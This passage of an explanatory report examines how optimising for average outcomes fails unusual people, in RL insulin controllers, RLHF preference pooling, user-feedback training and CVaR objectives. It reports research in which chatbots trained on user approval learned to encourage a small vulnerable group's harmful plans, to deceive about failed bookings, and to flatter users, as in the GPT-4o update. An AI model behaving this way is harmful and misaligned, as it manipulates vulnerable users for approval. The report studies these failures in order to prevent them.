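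For 29 of the patients, the penalty also ruled out withholding insulin, because their glucose would eventually pass 1,000 without it. Only adolescent#002 stayed below 1,000 untreated for a full ten-day run, so a controller could give this patient no insulin without incurring the penalty.

Rough arithmetic shows why never dosing was attractive. Training weighted each future step at 99% of the one before, so a constant loss adds up to 100 times its size. If untreated glucose settled at 400, the total loss would be about 5,600 points, compared with about 650 for good control at a risk of 6.5. Learning to dose well would therefore reduce the loss by about 5,000 points, while one fatal mistake would add 100,000. A policy with more than a 5% chance of such a mistake would score better by never dosing. Early in training, a controller doses more or less at random, so its chance could easily exceed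 5%. Fox and colleagues blame the size of the penalty relative to ordinary rewards, and report that the network soon stopped trying anything else. The steep risk of low glucose probably contributed by making early experiments with insulin look worse, but they did not test this.

In the simulator, Adolescent#002 needs 62 units of insulin a day, the second highest requirement among the ten adolescents.

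Each policy was for a single patient, so the harm did not come from averaging over people in the usual way. But all 30 patients shared a training method: the reward, the penalty and its thresholds, and the network settings, which Fox and colleagues had tuned on three patients they considered challenging but representative. A threshold of 1,000 suited everyone else. Giving each person a separate policy therefore does not remove the problem if developers choose the method for all of them by how well it works on most.

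The failure was simple to fix once noticed. Fox and colleagues started with a network already trained on another patient in the same age group, which gave reasonable doses from the outset, then adjusted it to the new patient without the penalty. Adolescent#002's time above range fell to 39.2%.

Summary figures could easily have hidden the case. If the other 29 patients each spent 26% of the time above range, one patient at 97% would raise the average to 28.4% and leave the median at 26%. Fox and colleagues found it because they plotted every patient separately. Rare failures were also hard to detect. The version that started from another patient's network had 20 catastrophic failures in 9,000 ten-day test runs, but none occurred in the first five test scenarios, which covered more than 12 years of simulated time.

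### Training on one patient

Fox and colleagues trained and tested on the same patients, but Kwon and colleagues tested controllers on new ones. They compared eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, all of which train under a cap on average danger of the kind described earlier. The controllers recommended meals and insulin doses. There were nine cohorts, one for each combination of age group (children, adolescents or adults) and condition (type 1 diabetes, type 2 with a pump, or type 2 without one). In each cohort, they trained on one patient and tested on the nine others, and each test lasted seven simulated days.

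On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms kept glucose in range 83% to 89% of the time and met the researchers' safety targets of more than 80% time in range and a risk index below 5. The same seven missed both targets on the unseen patients, whose glucose was in range 74% to 78% of the time. Time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points, or about two to three hours a day. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, kept glucose in range 37% of the time on its training patients and 39% on the others, so it had failed to learn the task.

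Kwon and colleagues trained on one patient, an extreme case, to imitate a setting where patient data are scarce. In the dose example, a clinic that learned from one typical patient would give everyone 10 units, and atypical patients would lose 36 each. One time in ten, the clinic would learn from an atypical patient and give everyone 4 units, and the other 90% would lose 36 each. Most developers would train on many virtual patients, as Xie and colleagues do in their prostate cancer simulation, and the fall should then be smaller. The experiment therefore shows that meeting a safety limit on one patient is weak evidence of meeting it on others, but it does not measure how much harm to expect from a controller trained on a broad population.

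The fall may also occur because some patients are harder to control than others, however the controller is trained. Separating the two causes would require training a controller on each unseen patient to show how well that patient could do. There is some evidence that the training patients were not simply the easy ones. Kwon and colleagues took their 30 patients from the same open-source library as Fox and colleagues, who had found two of the three training patients, child#001 and adult#001, reliably difficult. But Kwon and colleagues also altered the physiology, so the comparison is only suggestive.

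Those alterations also limit the variety among the patients. Kwon and colleagues simulated type 2 diabetes by applying the same changes to every type 1 patient, such as 15% more body weight and a fixed increase in insulin resistance. The type 1 patients have an average resting glucose of about 140 mg/dL, as in the 2008 version of the simulator, which suggests that they predate the 2013 corrections. If so, much of the variation among the simulated type 2 patients comes from differences between healthy adults.

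The headline figures are averages. Kwon and colleagues break their results down by algorithm and diabetes type but not by patient, and their margins of error describe differences between training runs. An average fall of 10 points across nine patients could mean that all nine lost 10 points, which would call for better training in general. It could also mean that two lost 45 and seven lost nothing, which would call for finding out what was different about those two.

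### A shield around the policy

Kwon and colleagues' remedy leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds a shield, a filter that checks actions before the patient receives them. At each five-minute step, the policy assigns a probability to every combination of insulin dose and meal. The shield then acts according to the current glucose level.

Below 60 mg/dL, the shield strongly favors carbohydrate and penalizes all insulin. From 60 to 80, it makes no forecasts, because small errors there had caused it to recommend food repeatedly. At 80 or above, it forecasts the patient's glucose for each of the policy's most likely doses combined with every possible meal size. If a forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold somewhat under 180, the shield makes that combination much less likely to be chosen. A separate rule discourages large doses when glucose is between 70 and 180.

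The forecasts adapt to the patient, although the policy does not. The forecasting model has learned a set of basic glucose patterns, and it predicts each person's glucose as a weighted mixture of them. It finds the weights *w* by fitting the person's own recent data:

$$w^* = \arg\min_w \;\lVert Gw - y\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The columns of *G* are the basic patterns, *y* is how the person's glucose actually changed, and the last term keeps the weights from becoming extreme when there is little data. Kwon and colleagues do not say whether the model's training data included the patients they later treated as unseen. If it did, the shield had an advantage that the policies lacked.

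The table shows, in percentage points, how much time in range each algorithm lost on unseen patients without the shield, and how much the shield changed it for each type of diabetes.

| Algorithm | Change on unseen patients, no shield | Effect of shield, type 1 | Effect of shield, type 2 with pump | Effect of shield, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | −10.6 | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
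| CUP | −11.7 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | −12.7 | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | −10.5 | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PPO-Lag | −10.1 | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | −8.9 | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | −8.4 | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| PCPO | +2.0 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

In their abstract, Kwon and colleagues cite gains of 13 to 14 points, but only two algorithms, CPO and PPO-Lag, achieved these, and only for type 2 patients with pumps. For type 1 patients, they report an average gain of 6.08 points, which matches the average for only the six algorithms that improved. The average across all eight is 4.5 points.

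The shield didn't help PCPO because it mostly chooses among actions to which the policy already assigns high probability, and nearly all of PCPO's were bad. Under three algorithms, type 2 patients without pumps spent more time in range with the shield but had more variable glucose. Kwon and colleagues attribute the added variability to the emergency carbohydrate, which prevents a dangerous low by causing a sudden rise. Results could also depend heavily on chance during training. With the shield, RCPO kept unseen type 2 patients with pumps in range 84.5% of the time on average, but the standard deviation across three training runs was 18.3 points.

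A simpler shield used fixed rules like those in some existing pumps, such as blocking insulin when glucose is under 100 and falling. For CPO in type 1 diabetes, it cut the rate of low-glucose events from 12.4% to 1.8%, compared with 5.5% for the forecasting shield. But the rate of high-glucose events rose from 0.3% to 7.1% under the fixed rules and fell slightly under the forecasting shield. The overall risk index, which gives extra weight to lows, worsened under the fixed rules and improved under the forecasting shield. Kwon and colleagues reasonably prefer the forecasting shield, though a patient especially prone to severe lows might prefer the fixed rules.

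Simulation could show exactly which patients gain from the shield. Running every patient with and without it, and counting those who do worse with it, would give a harm rate relative to the unshielded policy. The published averages are not enough to calculate this rate.

The shield does come with a guarantee for each action it permits. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − *α*, the forecast never overestimates a patient's glucose by more than *ε* during the forecast period. If the shield rejects every action whose forecast falls below 70 + *ε*, then any action it permits will keep the patient's true glucose at or above 70 with probability at least 1 − *α*. This follows because the true glucose is at most *ε* below a forecast that never drops below 70 + *ε*.

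The assurance then depends on *ε*, which Kwon and colleagues set to 10 mg/dL for everyone, roughly twice the forecasting model's typical error of 4.4 on pooled test data. On their unseen test set, however, the average error was about 8 for adults with type 2 diabetes, 13 for adults with type 1 and 30 for children with type 1. A margin of 10 gives those children little assurance unless nearly all the errors are underestimates. Adapting the forecasts to each child lowered the average error only from 31 to 30.

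A margin of 30 would suit the children better, but it would raise their lower threshold from 80 to 100 mg/dL. The shield would then block many more doses, and the children would spend more time with high glucose. Applying that margin to everyone would cause the same problems for adults whose forecasts are already accurate.

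## What happens to unusual users when chatbots are trained on pooled approval?

Insulin researchers can judge a dose by measuring the patient's glucose. Chatbot developers have no comparable way to measure whether a reply was good for the person who asked, so they train chatbots on people's opinions of replies. This can produce chatbots that both neglect and exploit unusual users.

### From many choices to one score

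In the usual form of RLHF, people see two replies to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every reply *a* a score *r*(*a*). They assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

Two replies with equal scores each win half the time. A 1-point lead wins 73% of the time, and a 3-point lead wins 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score highly.

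The formula gives each reply one score, regardless of who is choosing. If 80% of people choose one reply and 20% choose the other, the fitted model treats everyone as mildly preferring the more popular reply but choosing the other a fifth of the time.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. The chatbot can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, or leave it out. High-income students, who make up 80% of users, would slightly prefer not to hear about it. The other 20% need to know about it to work out how to afford college.

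Suppose leaving out the grant benefits each high-income student (80% of students) by 1 point and harms each low-income student (20%) by 20 points. The average effect is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2, so even a developer who cared only about the average should want the chatbot to mention the grant. But 80% of the choices favor leaving it out, so the fitted score for omitting it is higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If the omission harmed low-income students by 2,000 points instead of 20, the scores would not change, because students would make the same choices, which show the reply each person prefers but not how much it matters to them.

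In the dose example, pooled choices serve atypical patients worse than the ordinary average does. Suppose patients compare pairs of doses between 4 and 10 units, and each picks the dose closer to what they need. The higher dose gets 90% of the votes in every pair, so the fitted reward is highest at 10 units. Each atypical patient then has a loss of 36, compared with 29.16 under the ordinary average.

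Real people are less consistent, and their inconsistency gives a little information about how much they care. Someone who barely cares will sometimes pick either reply, while someone who cares a great deal will almost always pick the same one. Suppose high-income students prefer the omission by 1 point and choose it 73% of the time, while low-income students prefer the mention by 5 points and choose it 99% of the time. The omission now gets only 59% of all choices, but it still wins even though its average effect is slightly negative. Raising the low-income students' preference from 5 points to 50 barely changes the vote, because they were already choosing the mention nearly every time.

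*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes inferring the strength of people's preferences, which comparisons don't record, from how quickly they choose, since strong preferences tend to produce fast decisions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that comparisons also leave out the reason for a choice and don't separate what people want for themselves from what they think would be good for the public.

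### What the pooled score measures

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data spread evenly over all pairs of replies, the fitted reward ranks replies in the same order as the Borda count. This is an old voting rule that gives candidates points according to their position on each voter's list. If *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of choices that favor *a* over *b*, and there are *m* replies in the set, the Borda count of *a* is

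$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_b p(a,b)$$

So a reply's score depends on how many alternatives each person ranks below it, regardless of how much more they like it. It also depends on which alternatives are in the set. Suppose developers add four filler replies to the college example. Everyone likes the fillers less than the reply that mentions the grant, but low-income students like them more than the reply that omits it. The reply that omits the grant still wins 80% of its comparisons. The reply that mentions it wins 20% of comparisons against the one that omits it and 100% against each filler, an average of 84%. It now has the higher score, even though nobody has changed their mind about the two original replies.

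That outcome helps the minority only by accident. It is an example of a known fault in the Borda count, which can reject an option that beats every other option head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this fault among the properties that RLHF inherits.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward fitted to pooled comparisons ranks replies by their true average value if people's disagreements have the same spread for every reply. This might be roughly true of small matters of style, but it fails for the Pell Grant, where one reply matters far more to some people than to others. They also prove that if people always choose what they prefer, no algorithm can reliably recover the average from comparisons alone, however many it receives. They don't think adding up the intensity of people's preferences would be a complete solution either, because catering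 to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar problem in real human judgments. Anthropic had published a set of comparisons in which some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on each part and a third on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful replies. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful reply higher in 3.7% of cases, the model trained on helpfulness in 52.4%, and the combined model in 25.1%. Here the raters differed in their instructions rather than their needs, but the combined model still had no information about whose standard applied.

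Training on pooled approval can serve users poorly even on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe RLHF as fitting the preferences of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's choices. They compare the average benefit of the resulting chatbot with the highest average developers could have reached if they had known every user's preferences exactly. The ratio between the two depends on how decisively people choose. If each person supplies one comparison and would pick a perfect reply over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, then in the worst case no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average.

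For users who choose decisively, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as this limit. It can become exponentially worse when training also keeps the chatbot close to its starting model, as developers normally do. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture beats in head-to-head comparisons, and it achieves the best possible guarantee. Typical losses could be much smaller than these worst cases, but the worst cases still undermine the defense that RLHF sacrifices a few people for the good of the rest, because RLHF may not benefit the rest either.

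### Separating the groups

An obvious response is to train a reward model for each group. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tried this with 60 simulated raters, of whom 20 preferred concise replies, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. The raters made 971 comparisons. A clustering algorithm sorted the feedback into three groups without seeing the true labels, and the researchers fitted a separate reward model to each group.

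The pooled model predicted raters' choices correctly 46.9% of the time, while the separate models did so 67.9% of the time. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

The gain in accuracy is large, though the baseline is peculiar, since random guessing would have been right half the time. The 6.3-point narrowing of the gap is much less certain and could easily be due to chance. A quarter of the raters were in the test set, so each group's figure probably rests on about 80 comparisons and has a standard error of more than 5 points. The group with the highest accuracy under pooling also had the lowest under separate models, although its own accuracy rose from 56.2% to 63.5%.

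Gopinadh and colleagues call one group the majority and the others minorities, but all three groups had the same number of raters. The experiment therefore shows that conflicting tastes can spoil a shared reward model, but it did not test whether a large group outvotes a small one. The tastes also differed only in style, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with the new rewards. MaxMin-RLHF also uses separate reward models, and trains for whichever group has the lowest reward.

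### Two users in a hundred

A chatbot can also learn directly from its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated this with small models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, an early result from 2024.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that already had safety training. In one of their four settings, users tell a chatbot therapist about a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft. Each message comes with notes on the user's history and character. Another copy of Llama plays the user and rates the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. A training algorithm called KTO then made the approved kind of reply more likely and the rejected kind less likely. They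 repeated the cycle with new conversations until the ratings stopped rising.

When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the model stopped following its safety training within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it. The trained model compared this to a temporary loan and suggested ways to avoid being noticed.

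The researchers then made most users reward sound advice and only 2% reward encouragement. The notes described this 2% as gullible or overdependent on the therapist. The model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Such a small group can have this effect because the model could distinguish its members from other users, as the controller could distinguish atypical patients when it gave them 16 units. The training method may also have amplified the group's influence. As published, the algorithm selects from all of a round's conversations together, so if the 2% gave the highest ratings, they could have supplied nearly a third of the positive examples.

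Removing the word "gullible" from the notes did not prevent the effect. In follow-up tests, half of the users rewarded harmful replies. When the notes differed only in saying that these users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to use the color, faster than in the original version. When the notes and opening messages were identical, the model had to infer the type of user from the conversation, and it gave harmful replies to 75% of the users who rewarded them and 20% of those who did not. Imperfect targeting can therefore also harm people outside the vulnerable group.

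Standard benchmarks did not detect the problem. When 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, the resulting model scored about the same as the original on two benchmarks for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and one for toxic language. This is unsurprising, since the benchmark questions did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful behavior. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. In another setting, a second model screened out deceptive conversations before training. The chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but started talking users out of booking.

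How far this result applies to real chatbots depends partly on how realistic the simulated feedback is. Williams and colleagues concede that it does not represent typical users, and argue only that a small minority might plausibly behave this way. That seems reasonable, and the 2% result does not depend on a stronger assumption. But the simulated minority rewarded harm very consistently and came with a written character sketch, which both made the pattern easier to learn. Real developers also combine user ratings with other rewards. The experiment shows that a known training method can produce targeted harm, but does not estimate how often it does.

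### Approval from real users

Later evidence supports part of the mechanism outside a simulation, showing that real users' approval can favor conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of conversations with Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, for example by distorting their beliefs or steering them away from their own values, received a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations in general. The comparison covers only people who chose to leave a rating, and it does not show what would happen if a developer trained on those ratings.

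In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

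Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small test liked the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose to trust the favorable results over the expert testers. It began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

This is close to what Williams and colleagues had warned about, but it does not confirm their account, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and described its explanation as an early assessment. Anyone could see the flattery, so the failure was much easier to notice than targeted harm would be, and OpenAI recognized the problem within days. If the model had behaved this way with only 2% of users, the test results would have looked at least as good and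 far fewer people would have seen anything wrong.

### Users too few to move an average

The users at greatest risk may be much rarer than 2%. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people are in more than one group. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) cites a figure of over 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025, so 0.15% is about a million people a week and 0.07% is about half a million.

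OpenAI warns that the estimates could change significantly as its methods improve. Rare conditions are hard to count because false alarms can outnumber real cases even when the false alarm rate is low. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary users would flag more than six of them for every user who was planning suicide.

Groups this small hardly affect an average. If an update turned every user in the 0.15% from approving of ChatGPT to disapproving of it, overall approval would fall by 0.15 percentage points. With approval starting around 80%, a test that collected one rating per user would need more than a million users on each version to detect that fall reliably. Approval would not fall at all if the update harmed these users in a way they liked.

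OpenAI responded by looking for these users specifically. It worked with more than 170 clinicians to define good and bad replies, trained its default model to recognize distress and point people toward real-world help, and rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to the tests it runs before every release. The company estimates that replies falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common in these areas. It published only this relative change, so the number of remaining bad replies is unknown.

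OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores for the versions before and after the change, where 1 means that every reply was acceptable. The score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 for conversations involving delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance. These figures probably exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. An older test of conversations about self-harm intent, which put the earlier version at less of a disadvantage, showed a smaller rise, from 0.874 to 0.933. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found that it gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

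Reports a year later were less encouraging. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported that the version for teenagers failed in five key areas when the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested it. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, reported that a safeguard meant to alert parents had failed. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team of human reviewers that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review.

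### The same answer for a different person

A reply that is safe for most people can be unsafe for the person who receives it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much a safety rating changes when the judge knows who is asking. They wrote general questions about health and money, based on Reddit posts, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advising invented profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user might have a low income, a chronic illness and little social support.

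Another language model, OpenAI's o3, then rated each answer twice, once without a user profile and once with one, on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). Without profiles, answers scored about 5 (safe). With profiles, the same answers scored about 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable users and 5 or 6 for users with low vulnerability.

The chatbots had not seen the profiles, so they could not adapt their answers to them. In a second study, the researchers included up to five facts about the user with each question. The rating for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating the judge gave without a profile. The facts that professionals considered most relevant helped no more than those users said they would mention, largely because the two lists were nearly the same.

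The main weakness is that Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge model's ratings against those of doctors or financial advisers. The judge may lower its rating because a profile that mentions illness, debt and isolation sounds worrying, whether or not the answer would cause harm. Ratings stayed the same or rose for users with low vulnerability, so profiles do not simply make the judge harsher. This makes the direction of the result more credible than its size, because it doesn't show that a drop of two points is accurate.

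Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied real users instead of invented ones. They recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who donated their complete ChatGPT histories, and found 15,555 conversations about health. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the replies using the rubric from *Safe for Whom?*. When it rated them without seeing any earlier history, 21% to 26% of health conversations, depending on the country, contained at least one reply rated 3 or below, which the researchers call high-risk.

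For 5,657 of the conversations, the user had revealed relevant facts in earlier chats. The researchers built a profile from these facts and had the judge rate the replies again.

| Country | Conversations rated twice | High-risk without profile | High-risk with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% |

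About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe were rated high-risk once the judge knew about the user. About three times as many scores fell as rose, so the shift is probably not just random variation between readings, which should move scores both ways. The high-risk share rose most, by 26 to 30 percentage points, for fitness and lifestyle advice, where a workout that is fine for most people can injure someone recovering from surgery.

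Differences between groups also appeared only with the profiles. Age had little connection with risk without them, but when they were included, conversations with users aged 36 or over were 1.46 times as likely to move into the high-risk category as those with users aged 18 to 25. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute this to the illnesses, medications and distress that older users had disclosed, not to ChatGPT treating them differently. The problem is that these users needed different treatment. In the high-risk cases the researchers examined, ChatGPT had often used information about the user to personalize the tone and content of a reply without adding a warning or a referral.

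The high-risk rate rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. Part of the rise may come from the scoring, because each conversation receives the score of its worst reply. If newer models hold longer conversations, they have more chances to produce a bad reply, even if each reply is as safe as before.

The participants were paid crowdworkers, so the rates do not describe these countries as a whole. The study measures judged risk, not actual injuries. One author read 128 high-risk conversations and found a concrete fault in every one. This is some evidence that the judge's high-risk ratings were justified, but the author did not look for dangerous replies the judge had missed. The rubric came from Kempermann and colleagues, so the two studies could share any bias in it.

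### Companion chatbots in a crisis

Chatbots designed for companionship may attract people who are lonely or distressed. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared two of these, Character.AI and Replika, with four general chatbots. A language model played six people in suicidal crisis, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow. In half the conversations the person had suicidal thoughts but no plan, and in the other half they had a plan. The researchers ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each.

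GPT-5.4 judged every reply and flagged harmful behavior such as validating hopelessness, discouraging professional care or helping with a plan. The table shows how many conversations had at least five such flags.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
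| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

A chatbot could recognize the crisis and still cause harm. Grok responded to the seriousness of the situation in 85% of conversations but had one of the highest rates of harmful behavior. The companion apps often listened without judgment but rarely referred the person to crisis services. When the person had a plan, Replika's average number of harmful flags per conversation rose from 6 to 18, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3.

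The judge comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, so it could favor that model. Six experts reviewed the flag definitions, but the published validation does not cover how the judge applied them to the conversations. Neither weakness is likely to explain a difference as large as that between 10% and 80%, but small differences in the ranking deserve little weight.

The cause is less clear. Liao and colleagues suspect that companion apps behave this way because their makers design them to keep users engaged, which would make this another case of approval diverging from welfare. But they tested only finished products, and acknowledge that their data cannot separate the effects of training, system prompts and product design. Grok also did badly, though it is not a companion app.

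## Can a risk-sensitive objective protect people in the tail?

One response to the harm that an average can hide is to keep the same kind of policy and the same data but minimize an objective that gives bad cases more weight. The most widely studied is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, which came to machine learning from finance. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the loss of the worst case.

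### What CVaR measures

Minimizing the average over the worst cases is awkward, because the cases that count as worst change whenever the policy does. In 2000 the mathematicians Rockafellar and Uryasev gave an equivalent formula that avoids the problem:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(L - t,\, 0)\right] \right\}$$

Here *L* is the loss and *t* is a threshold. The expectation is the average amount by which losses exceed *t*, counting losses below *t* as zero. The best *t* is the smallest loss in the worst fraction. A developer can search for the policy and the threshold together. Duchi and colleagues point out that this is a single convex problem if the loss is convex, so standard methods can solve it.

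In the dose example, at the usual dose of 9.4 units and with α = 0.5, the best threshold is 0.36, the typical patients' loss. Atypical patients make up a tenth of the population and their loss exceeds the threshold by 28.8, so the mean excess is 2.88. Dividing by 0.5 and adding 0.36 gives a CVaR of 6.12.

There is a second way to reach the same number. CVaR is the highest average loss that anyone could produce by reweighting the population, provided that no case counts for more than 1/α times its normal weight:

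$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \max_{w}\; \mathbb{E}[wL] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le w \le \frac{1}{\alpha},\;\; \mathbb{E}[w] = 1$$

At α = 0.5, each patient's weight can at most double. In the worst case, every atypical patient's weight doubles, which raises their share from 10% to 20%, and the average becomes 0.2 × 29.16 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 6.12.

This dual form explains why CVaR is attractive when nobody can list the groups that matter. If a group makes up at least α of the population, counting only its members is an allowed reweighting, so its average loss can't exceed the CVaR. Smaller groups get a weaker guarantee. If CVaR at 10% is 9 and losses are never negative, a group making up 1% of the population could still have an average loss as high as 90.

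### The dose example

With squared error, the best dose is the weighted average of the doses patients need. When α is at least 0.2, the worst reweighting gives atypical patients a weight of 0.1/α, so the best dose is 10 − 0.6/α.

| α | Best single dose | Loss per typical patient | Loss per atypical patient | Average loss | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 | 0.36 | 29.16 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 1.44 | 23.04 | 3.60 | 5.76 |
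| 0.3 | 8.0 | 4.00 | 16.00 | 5.20 | 8.00 |
| 0.2 or below | 7.0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |

At α = 0.2, each atypical patient counts five times, so the two types have equal weight and the dose is 7, halfway between their needs. A smaller α doesn't change the dose, because any dose below 7 would leave typical patients worse off than atypical ones.

Moving from the mean to α = 0.5 cuts each atypical patient's loss by about a fifth and raises the average loss by only 11%. Going all the way to 7 units nearly triples the average loss, an increase discussed later in the comparison of remedies.

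The right α also depends on how rare the atypical patients are. If they made up 1% of the population, minimizing CVaR at 10% would give a dose of 9.4, and each of them would have a loss of 29.16. That is the same loss they have under the plain average when they make up 10%.

### How to train on the worst cases

A dose can be found with algebra, but a controller or chatbot has to learn by trial. Policy-gradient methods run the current policy many times, then make the actions from good runs more likely and those from bad runs less likely. In *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014), Tamar, Glassner and Mannor adapted this to CVaR. The developer samples *N* runs, finds the return *q* that cuts off the worst fraction α, discards every run above it, and updates the policy from the rest:

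$$\nabla J_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le q} (R_i - q) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

*R*ᵢ is the total return of run *i*, and the last sum is the direction that makes that run's actions more likely. Since *R*ᵢ − *q* is never positive, the update can only make the actions in the worst runs less likely, in proportion to how far each run's return fell below the cutoff *q*.

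This wastes data. At α = 0.05, a batch of 1,000 simulated patients leaves 50 to learn from, and the variance of the estimate rises by a factor of about 20. The discarded runs are also the ones that went well, a problem that *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) calls "blindness to success". Learning can stop altogether if the only outcomes are success and failure and more than a fraction α of runs fail, because every remaining run then has the same return and *R*ᵢ − *q* is zero for all of them.

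For a fixed *t*, minimizing the mean excess in the threshold formula is the same as minimizing the average loss after raising every loss below *t* to *t*. For returns, this means capping the high values. *Return Capping* (2025) uses this to learn from every run instead of discarding most of them.

Greenberg and colleagues instead change which tasks the policy trains on. Their algorithm, RoML, learns which tasks produce low returns and samples them more often, so that each batch contains mostly hard tasks and none are discarded. They tested it on simulated robots whose mass, shape or goal varied from task to task, in 18 combinations of environment and learning method. RoML raised the average return on the worst 5% of tasks in all 18, and in five it also slightly raised the overall average. For a running robot of varying mass, RoML raised the worst-5% return from 1,072 to 1,259, while the simple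 version that discards the easy tasks scored 38.

RoML requires some control over which cases appear in training. Developers who use virtual patients can simulate an insulin-sensitive child as often as they like, but those who train on real users generally can't choose which users arrive.

### Badly served or just unlucky?

CVaR protects the worst of whatever cases the developer ranks, and in most of this research those cases are outcomes rather than people. Suppose an atypical 5% of people always lose 10, while each of the others has a 10% chance of losing 20 and otherwise loses nothing. The atypical people lose five times as much on average, 10 compared with 2.

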